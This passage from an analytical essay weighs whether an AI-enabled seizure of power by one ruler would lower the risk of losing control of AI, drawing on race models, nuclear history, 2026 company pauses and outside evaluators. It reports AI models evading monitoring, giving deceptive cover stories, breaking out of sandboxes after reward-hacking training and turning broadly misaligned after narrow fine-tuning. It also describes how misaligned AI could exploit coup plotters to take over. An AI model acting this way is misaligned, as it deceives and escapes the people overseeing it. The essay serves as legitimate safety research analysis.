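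A ruler might also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, waiting 50 years to launch it might make sense. He doubts that weaker AI would lower death rates quickly, partly because new treatments must go through long clinical trials. A dictator could skip the trials, at some personal risk.

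Bostrom also worries about the opposite failure, delaying too long. People who dread a decision can keep putting it off. He writes that competitors would probably prevent this from going on forever, but a single dominant actor might delay indefinitely. He counts that as a loss because nobody would ever get the benefits of superintelligence. Someone concerned only about losing control of AI could welcome the delay, as long as the ruler kept everyone else from building a dangerous system.

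### Internal time pressure

The people who hold power after a seizure may also race against one another. *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the result "internal time pressure" and describes how it could arise even in very favourable conditions.

In the post's scenario, a project has found ways to make its members more intelligent. It tries each new method on a quarter of them first, in case of side effects. The group then builds a limited AI, which runs the members' minds as software, keeps them sane and gives them unlimited time to think. No outside project can threaten them. The limited AI will let them launch a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own judgement, if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

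After a while, the newest and most capable members realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may lose their votes and their say over the sovereign AI. They could confess and accept that risk. But the group already has a popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goals, with no known serious flaws, though nobody has examined it in depth. The newest members therefore have reason to press for an immediate launch. They are probably the most persuasive people in the group, and they can truthfully say that waiting is dangerous, since the next method might change somebody's values too.

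The post argues that people clever enough to build the limited AI could still miss a flaw in the proposal, because building an AI with chosen goals and judging whether those goals are good are different skills. Similarly, putting a man on the moon is different from predicting how the space programme will affect society. The post's example is a well-known proposal for combining everyone's wishes into a goal for AI, which turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others. The flaw went unnoticed for years.

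The scenario is elaborate, and the post concedes that each detail makes it less likely. It is also about people who give an AI bad goals, while the seizure argument is about AI that pursues goals of its own. But the pressure to hurry exists whenever a faction expects to lose influence. In the post's second, simpler example, launching requires a two-thirds majority of ordinary voters, and the group that currently has two thirds is shrinking every year.

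Dictatorships can produce such factions. An ailing ruler's allies may expect the successor to dismiss them, and a security chief may expect a purge. Suppose a faction runs the AI project, and a new system has a 40% risk of escaping control if launched today but would have only a 10% risk after five more years of research. The faction thinks it has an even chance of still being in charge by then. If it places no value on its opponents' success, launching now is worth 0.6 to it (a 60% chance of success) and waiting is worth 0.45 (half of 0.9), so it will launch. If it values its opponents' success half as much as its own, waiting is worth 0.675, so it will wait. The two options are equal when it values its opponents' success one third as much as its own. Enmity inside a regime could therefore matter much as it does between Armstrong's racing teams.

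A ruler with undisputed authority would have less of this problem. So would one who had replaced officials and soldiers with loyal AI systems, as Forethought fears. Replacing them would leave fewer human factions with a reason to hurry, but it would make the ruler more dependent on AI.

### Holding power over people who object

A usurper may need AI systems to stay in power, unlike an elected government that pauses AI development. People who never accepted the new government would look for ways around its surveillance and for weaknesses in the systems that police them. Hidden projects would get more out of the same chips each year. If the ruler stopped improving the government's AI systems, opponents would slowly catch up, so the ruler would have reason to keep going even with no foreign competitor left. Economic growth from better AI could also help win the public's cooperation.

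It is hard to say how strong this pressure would be. A ruler with nearly all the world's chips could run more copies of an existing system, which would probably be safer than building a more capable one. Carlsmith thinks that narrow systems and less autonomous ones might provide many of the benefits people want from more dangerous AI, though he expects the trade-offs to be harsher than supporters of this approach hope. If he is right, a ruler could stop work on general-purpose AI and still improve surveillance tools.

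That would be easier in quiet times than during a revolt. A ruler who expects an uprising next month has as much reason to skip safety tests as a company that expects a rival's product next month, and may have more to lose. Binder notes that actors who care about their own survival, or that of their ideals, will accept more risk than is best for humanity, and gives the example of a government threatened by nuclear war. The same applies to a ruler threatened by a coup. A 5% yearly chance of being overthrown and killed would put even a young ruler at roughly the 32% threshold in the table, if superintelligence would remove the threat.

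### The Manhattan Project after Germany fell behind

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is a rough test of what happens when a race ends. Many of its scientists, including refugees from Europe, had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Most of the scientists didn't hear of this yet, but they all knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945.

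Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified at his 1954 security clearance hearing that he didn't think they had ever worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. They tested the first bomb on July 16, ten weeks after the surrender.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. He left in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate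 about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He wrote that most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat also remembered hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

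The reasons Rotblat lists could easily apply to the staff of a sole controller's AI project. The staff would be curious about a system they had nearly finished and would have careers to protect, and their leaders could find a new purpose for the system.

But the comparison with the atomic bomb project is poor in some respects. The United States was still fighting Japan, so it had a reason to hurry even after the German threat ended. The bomb's builders also did not expect it to act against them, whereas a ruler who feared that a new AI system might seize power would have a personal reason to stop.

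The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, are a closer parallel to a sole controller, and they give the third premise more support. Many scientists left Los Alamos for universities, and work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb went slowly. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The United States did move more slowly without a nuclear rival, and it sped up when one appeared. But it was a democracy at peace, and its leaders didn't need a hydrogen bomb to stay in office.

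### Companies that paused with rivals close behind

OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026 while it was still in a close race. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said in early August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety policy required.

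Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release and had put its largest frontier training run on hold. It also took on a continuing expense when it began monitoring its riskiest work with a system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports.

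OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. According to Condon, it was the second halt in three months, after one in July that followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring once the company uses the model internally.

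These pauses show that companies are sometimes willing to stop despite competition, which makes the baseline a little safer than the simplest models of a race imply. But the pauses were limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping, and Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI's August pause lasted only two weeks, while Carlsmith has years of delay in mind. A monopoly would be a real advantage for a ruler who wanted to stop for years, because they could do so without losing ground to anyone.

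The ruler might not want to stop, because much of the pressure on OpenAI came from outside. Lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website, though the company hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI slowed the Astra model because of a policy it had published, so outsiders could have noticed if it had ignored its own rules. A ruler who had overthrown a government could silence the lawmakers and evaluators, and probably wouldn't feel bound by a company's safety policy.

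The ruler would still have one strong reason to slow down, the fear of losing power to an AI system. That fear might be enough if the warning signs were clear and reached the ruler in time. In OpenAI's case, the incidents on government websites happened over the summer, and the company was still reviewing them when it announced the pause in late September.

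## Whether a single controller would do the safety work well

Slowing down gives a ruler time, but the fourth premise holds only if researchers use that time to make later systems safer and somebody judges correctly when the next one is safe enough to build. A sole controller would have more resources for both tasks than any company has now, but fewer people would be able to say that something had gone wrong.

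### What one project could pool

Computing power is probably the most valuable thing a ruler could pool. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the safety research, and those systems need chips. Racing companies use a large share of their chips to make models more capable. A ruler could move nearly all of that share to safety research, and could have researchers from formerly rival companies work on the same problems with the same data. Some researchers would refuse, since people who took up AI safety out of concern for humanity may not want to serve a usurper.

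A single project could also avoid repeating work. One outside researcher with employee-level access at Anthropic knew of safety research that several laboratories were duplicating. But the researcher proposed moving more of the work to external organisations, which doesn't require a monopoly. Some duplication is also useful, because two teams that test the same method separately may find different faults in it.

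A single controller would also have to choose what to work on. Carlsmith would spend the time mainly on real AI systems, including AI that does alignment research. People more pessimistic about current methods would rather abandon them and look for ways to make human researchers more capable first. Independent groups can pursue both approaches. A ruler could fund both too, but one with strong opinions might not, and years of work on the wrong approach would leave the next system about as dangerous as before.

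Security seems a clearer advantage, since one project has fewer networks and staff to guard than five, and stolen algorithms would help hidden projects catch up. Yet a thief who got into that one project would get everything. *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, analyzes a milder proposal, which is to merge Western projects to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). They couldn't tell whether a merged project would be more secure, because it might provoke more determined attacks. They expected a merger to end racing between Western companies, but thought it might make the race with China either faster or slower. On balance they guessed that a merger would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

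A ruler of the whole world would settle the doubt about China, so a successful seizure looks better than a merger if racing is the only concern. But concentrated power also affects safety. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar pointed out that rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single world power would have no rivals and might never change. If it backed a poor method of making AI safe, no other country could show that another worked better.

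Hadshar was still sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI in that interview, and worried about international bodies that would put all AI development into one institution. Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill are more enthusiastic about a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, in which an international body would govern the work but contract it out to several competing developers. That would keep some teams independent, but they would not each be free to race.

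### Approving the next system

Carlsmith pictures the decision to pause or continue coming up at each new level of capability, rather than one long halt in which researchers solve alignment for good. Whoever made that decision would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next system won't cause unacceptable harm.

He thinks this could work within one country much as it does for aircraft. Competing companies would submit safety cases to a regulator that builds no AI. The regulator's staff would see the trade secrets in each safety case and keep them from the other companies.

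Hostile countries can't easily trust a regulator that far. Suppose the United States wants approval for a new system, and the evidence for its safety reveals how American developers trained it. If some of the inspectors are Chinese, or might secretly work for China, American officials will assume the training methods leak immediately. Each request for approval would then help secret projects and shorten the pause.

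Carlsmith considers several ways around this. Countries could share their methods freely, but the leader would have to give up its lead in algorithms and be badly placed if the agreement collapsed. They could agree to stop without any procedure for approving new systems, but the pause would then have no planned end, which he regards as a significant failing. He also mentions AI-assisted verification and more thoroughly neutral inspectors, but only as possibilities. A power that imposes restraint has less of this trouble because nobody else has to approve what it builds.

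Trade secrets limit the sharing of safety information even between allies. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, mentioned earlier, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in late November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

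A sole controller would have no competitors to accelerate, apart from any hidden projects, so the worry about accelerating them would be a weaker reason for secrecy. This supports the fourth premise. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors. A ruler who had seized control would probably see many opponents as malicious actors, and so would still have this reason to keep safety information secret.

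The ruler would also lose the separation from developers that makes Carlsmith's domestic regulator useful. Carlsmith's example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. After a seizure, the person who decides whether a system is safe enough would also be the one who wants to use it.

### Bad news that doesn't reach the ruler

The lack of a reliable test for dangerous AI makes it more worrying to rely on one person's judgement. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque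 judgement. For now, anyone who declares a system safe is making an argument, and others can find its flaws only if they see the evidence.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued similarly in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that if only a small group inside a company knows what its best system can do and why its makers trust it, most of the world's experts can't point out mistakes. He was worried about AI companies, but a usurper's project would probably be at least as secretive.

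Inside such a project, fear can keep a lot of important information from reaching the ruler. Suppose a new system has a 40% chance of a fatal flaw, and engineers would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If they report everything they find, an all-clear lowers the chance of a flaw to about 12%. If they are frightened and report only a quarter of the flaws they find, it lowers the chance to about 35%. The ruler gets the same all-clear in both cases. In Bostrom's model, discussed earlier, an average person would launch once the risk had fallen to 19%. A ruler with the same standard who believed the risk was 12% would launch even if it was actually 35%.

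The Soviet nuclear industry had a problem of this sort. By 1983, engineers had found that in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly raise its power. The designers didn't correct the fault, and the operators on duty during the accident in April 1986 didn't know how dangerous it was. That August, Soviet officials put most of the blame on the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers didn't shift much of the blame to the design until 1992.

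Open societies make such mistakes too. Three months before Chernobyl, managers overruled engineers who had advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Within weeks the engineers were testifying to a presidential commission, which reported on the causes in June. Such an inquiry can prevent a second accident, but a loss of control of AI may leave nobody able to hold one. To prevent the first accident, people have to hear about near misses, and Chernobyl's operators had not heard enough about theirs.

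It doesn't follow that many developers are safer than one. As in Dewey's arithmetic, each launch adds another chance of disaster. The table extends the example above, on the assumptions that flaws in different systems are independent and that any one of them is enough to cause a loss of control:

| Share of discovered flaws that engineers report | Risk if one developer launches | If three launch | If five launch |
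|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 31% | 47% |
| Half | 29% | 64% | 81% |
| A quarter | 35% | 72% | 88% |

A badly informed ruler, at 35%, is slightly more dangerous than three competitors with perfectly honest engineers and safer than five. Companies that use similar methods tend to have the same flaws, which makes several launches less dangerous than the table implies. But racing companies also have reasons to ignore bad news, so the top row understates their risk.

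The safest combination is a single developer and engineers who report everything. A ruler who wanted this would have to end the race and then tolerate constant criticism. A regulator that let only one project at a time go forward could get much the same result while leaving critics alone.

### One person to deceive

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are especially vulnerable to AI. An AI trying to take power in a democracy would have to deal with many separate institutions, including the legislature, the courts and the press, while in an autocracy it might only have to win the trust of one suspicious person. Harari compares this to the case of Tiberius, the Roman emperor who withdrew to Capri and came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news of the empire.

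Suppose a misaligned system has a 60% chance of convincing any given person that it is safe. A lone ruler will then approve it 60% of the time. If five people must all approve it and each judges independently, the chance of approval falls to about 8%.

Real committees fall well short of that. If all five members rely on the same monitoring software, a system that fools the software fools all of them. They may also have the same training or the same boss. Mills's sources described some models giving deceptive "cover stories" to the people monitoring them, which would be a problem for a committee as well as for a dictator. Having several people decide helps only if they get their information in different ways.

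Hadshar expects the world to change so quickly that people will need AI to pick out what deserves their attention. In the interview, Hadshar applied this mainly to those who act as a check on power, such as journalists and the Supreme Court. A ruler who had replaced officials with AI systems would rely on this filtering even more, and the AI that summarised the safety tests for the ruler might be a copy of the one being tested.

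Dictators have often set their security services to watch one another, and a careful ruler who feared AI could address this problem in a similar way, by paying several teams to look for faults, using separately trained systems as monitors and rewarding anyone who found a good reason to stop. Such a ruler might want the truth more than a company with a product to sell does, because a rebellious AI would first have to get rid of whoever gives it orders.

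An honest warning can look like disloyalty. An adviser who calls the next system too dangerous to build is asking the ruler to go without something that might put down a revolt, and a ruler who took power by deceiving colleagues has good reason to suspect the adviser's motives. A misaligned AI could also encourage that suspicion, which may be easier than rebutting the warning.

### The outside checks of 2026

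How much scrutiny a seizure would destroy depends on how much there is now. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses some of the worst dangers. Long before release, a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor. According to Apollo, a final test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the incident arose much earlier in development. A sole controller might never release its best systems, so it would need evaluators who could see what happened internally.

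Anthropic began to allow this in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. It compared the arrangement to having bank examiners work inside the banks they oversee. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and decides what falls into them.

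OpenAI chose four outside assessors in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

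These terms are much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects the assessments to become deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

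Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He was glad the programme existed but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, whose own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

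Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluations with good access may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. An outside evaluator can publish a warning, but the company still decides what to train. But OpenAI has a safety committee that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring. The campaign adds that outsiders know little about when or why the committee requested these delays.

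These checks are new and fairly weak, and the companies set many of the terms themselves, so a seizure would destroy less working oversight than the number of evaluators and committees might suggest. However, evaluators can have an effect through people outside the company. METR's report on Anthropic led to calls for new regulation within weeks, as NPR describes, and the British committee wrote to the company by the end of the month. A new ruler could keep METR's staff in the building and let them read every internal message, so they might understand the systems better than they do today. But if they concluded that the next system was too dangerous to build, they could tell only the ruler.

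## The risk added by the seizure itself, and what success would show

A ruler can slow AI development and pay for safety research only if a human is still in charge when the seizure is over. The fifth premise is that the attempt adds less risk of losing control than success would remove. People attempting a seizure have to rely on AI more heavily than an ordinary developer does and are less able to check it.

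### Trusting AI with the decisive step

In the online discussion of Forethought's coup study, one participant argued that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust AI with the decisive step because they would have too few human supporters to carry it out without AI. They also couldn't easily use humans to control the AI while it acted, because most humans would oppose the plan.

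Suppose each person who reviews an AI system's work has a 10% chance of noticing in time that the system is pursuing its own goals. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 88% with twenty reviewers, but 27% if the only reviewers are three plotters. The real difference would be smaller, because reviewers who use the same tools tend to miss the same things. But the plotters can't add reviewers without risking exposure, since anyone who studied the work closely enough to notice misalignment might also notice the plot.

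Meanwhile the AI would gain much of what it needed for a takeover of its own, including authority over important systems and instructions to deceive people who might intervene. Afterwards the plotters would stay in charge only as long as the AI kept obeying them. They could have other AI systems monitor it, but somebody would have to check those too, and systems that one company trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

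Nobody sensible would try to seize control with an AI they knew to be misaligned, and Forethought considers a coup less likely when the misalignment is obvious. The dangerous attempts would therefore be those in which the AI had passed whatever tests the plotters gave it.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, podcast host Daniel Filan hoped that doubt about whether an AI system is aligned would deter the head of an AI company from using it to seize power. He reasoned that such people seem to have comfortable lives, and that a one in 20 chance of hastening an AI takeover is a lot to risk. Davidson wasn't convinced, because a company that has already decided to release a system despite a 5% or 0.5% risk of misalignment may see no reason to worry more when its leader considers using it to take power.

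Filan replied that the plan would also give the AI more power, in more places, than the company otherwise would. Davidson hadn't considered this and thought it a good point. But Davidson expected companies to put their AI systems everywhere with or without a coup, and Filan agreed that deploying them 20% more widely would probably not make the difference.

The risk the attempt adds therefore depends partly on how careless everyone else is. If companies are already giving barely tested systems control of important institutions, a plotter who does the same adds little risk. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies are at least somewhat more careful than that.

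Plotters also have a reason to hurry that companies don't, because they could go to prison if somebody exposes the plot before it succeeds. If there is a 5% chance of exposure each week, ten more weeks of safety tests bring the chance to about 40%. A company that stops for ten weeks may lose customers.

Small differences in an AI's trustworthiness could decide whether the attempt is worthwhile. In the earlier example comparing risks, the attempt lowered the total risk only if the chance of an AI takeover during it was below about 8.3%, and plotters have no existing test that can determine whether an AI meets that condition.

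### Training that spreads

An AI with good values might refuse to help overthrow a government, so plotters might train it to cooperate, which could change its behavior in ways they didn't intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow kind of harm can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

They fine-tuned the models, which means giving a finished model a short period of extra training. The training data was about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,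 a Chinese model for programmers.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. In one, the answers contained secure code, and the models stayed well behaved. In the other, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Those models showed no broad misalignment either. Betley and colleagues suspected that the request mattered because it gave an innocent reason for the flawed code.

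Other researchers have found the effect in many more models and subjects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares training on insecure and secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and reports that insecure code made all four less aligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The test used 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each.

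In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained some versions of the model on correct answers and others on wrong ones, then tested each version on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour. Only the versions trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

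The same spread appeared in reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. The model had no bad answers to copy this time, which suggests the broader misbehaviour is easy for a model to learn.

### Models that pass ordinary tests

Emergent misalignment may be harder to reverse than some experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. In Rao, Gong and colleagues' *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 examples seemed to be enough for a model trained on risky financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They concluded that both emergent misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the training data.

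Dubiński and colleagues found a more worrying problem with such cures. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and the models behaved almost perfectly on the usual test questions. But when they told the models to answer in a format resembling the programming examples, the misalignment came back. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in several of their experiments.

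| Model and training | Usual test questions | Questions framed like the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | close to 0% | 7.1% |

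The last row shows that one of the original controls was less harmless than it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4o showed hardly any misalignment after the same training. The fourth row is more encouraging because a lot of good training left only a trace of the problem.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

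This matters for a seizure because the plotters would have to test their AI in situations that differed from the actual attempt. An AI that had learned to misbehave only in circumstances like the attempt could pass those tests.

### How far the experiments apply

Davidson saw no reason why training an AI to be loyal to one person would teach it to be misaligned, although the training might make it better at deception. The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* accepts that loyalty training could affect other behaviour, but cites two studies in which trained loyalties worked as intended and other behaviour was unaffected.

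Wang and colleagues' results are also mixed. They tested a version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, but it showed no general misalignment. So an AI that obeys everyone isn't necessarily hostile. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for wrong answers, models without this safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. An obedient model may therefore be fairly safe at first but easier to corrupt later.

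How far bad behaviour spreads may depend on why it spreads. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, tentatively suggested that a model may settle during fine-tuning on a familiar kind of character who is bad in general. The text from which models learn contains nothing like an assistant that is malicious when it writes Python and kind the rest of the time.

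Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) give this idea some support in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified patterns of activity inside models that grew stronger as the models became misaligned. Strengthening a single pattern made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

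Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how similar the original model's internal representations of 822 test prompts were to those of the training examples. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models simply told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%.

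If Li and colleagues are right, training an AI to deceive officials wouldn't make it misbehave in every situation. But a ruler would still have reason to worry. An AI that had learned to lie to officials might well lie to the ruler about its own conduct, because the two situations are quite similar.

Most of these experiments judge a model by its written answers to short questions, often using another AI model as the judge. When Li and colleagues checked their judge, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings. Recommending a bank robbery also takes far less capability than carrying out a takeover, and a model that gave such advice in a quarter of its answers would be easy to catch.

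An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to how companies train their best systems. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model in 80 of the company's own training environments, knowing it could cheat in all of them. It learned to cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside computers to steal the answers, and it tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, it had never carried out an unauthorised attack.

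The model looked aligned in tests where it couldn't earn a high score by misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign of a self-preservation goal or any other goal beyond the task. It is therefore poor evidence that training for bad ends produces an AI whose goal is to rule. A plotter who used such a system might get false reports of success rather than a rebellion. But the researchers also found the misalignment very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests, and a small group of plotters would have far fewer people to run such tests than Anthropic has.

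Together, the experiments justify a somewhat higher estimate of how risky an attempt to seize control would be, mainly if the plotters have to train their AI to deceive people. They don't show that an AI would betray the people it had helped take power.

### The most optimistic leader

Several people, such as the leaders of closely matched AI companies, might be able to attempt a seizure at about the same time. Even if each of them cares only about reducing the risk for everybody, one of them is likely to act when nobody should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

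Suppose a seizure would do more harm than good, and each of N leaders has an independent probability p of wrongly judging that it would do more good. The probability that at least one leader makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five leaders who each have a 10% chance of error, the probability P that at least one errs is 41%. The calculation is the same as for a group that might include a reckless developer, but here all five may be careful and well-meaning. The most optimistic leader makes the decision, however sensible the group is on average.

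Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. In their example, each person's estimate of an action's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it positive. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

The leader who acts is also likely to have underestimated the danger by a lot. Suppose the true risk of an AI takeover during an attempt is 20%, and leaders' estimates of it typically miss by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The lowest of five such estimates will average about 11%, so the leader most willing to go ahead would expect roughly half the actual risk.

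One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was likely enough to justify telling his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he acted wrongly. Someone who seizes power to prevent a rival from causing an AI disaster could also overestimate the threat from that rival.

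To correct for the curse, they suggest that people share their evidence before deciding, or leave the decision to a vote or to existing laws. Someone who can do neither can still consider what it would mean if everyone else with the same opportunity had decided against acting. In one of their calculations, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of the action's value, but each of two people should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if it is at least about 1.

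Someone plotting to seize control has already rejected laws and votes, and cannot share the evidence widely without exposing the plot. The only check left is their own caution, which is hard to practise while trying to act before a rival does.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that society owes a lot to people who acted when most of their peers disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if past societies were too hostile to independent action. A seizure is also harder to correct than most acts of dissent. The public could read what Ellsberg leaked and decide that he was wrong, but a sole controller could silence anyone who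 decided that the seizure was wrong.

The 41% figure depends on the leaders making independent errors. Heads of AI companies read much of the same research and may use the same evaluators, so they would often be wrong together. If they all made the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken attempt would fall back to 10%. On the other hand, the model assumes that nobody wants power for its own sake, and a leader who does will find it easier to believe that taking power is safe.

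The curse can also prevent restraint. If a treaty needs all five leaders to agree and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks a good treaty.

### Success as evidence

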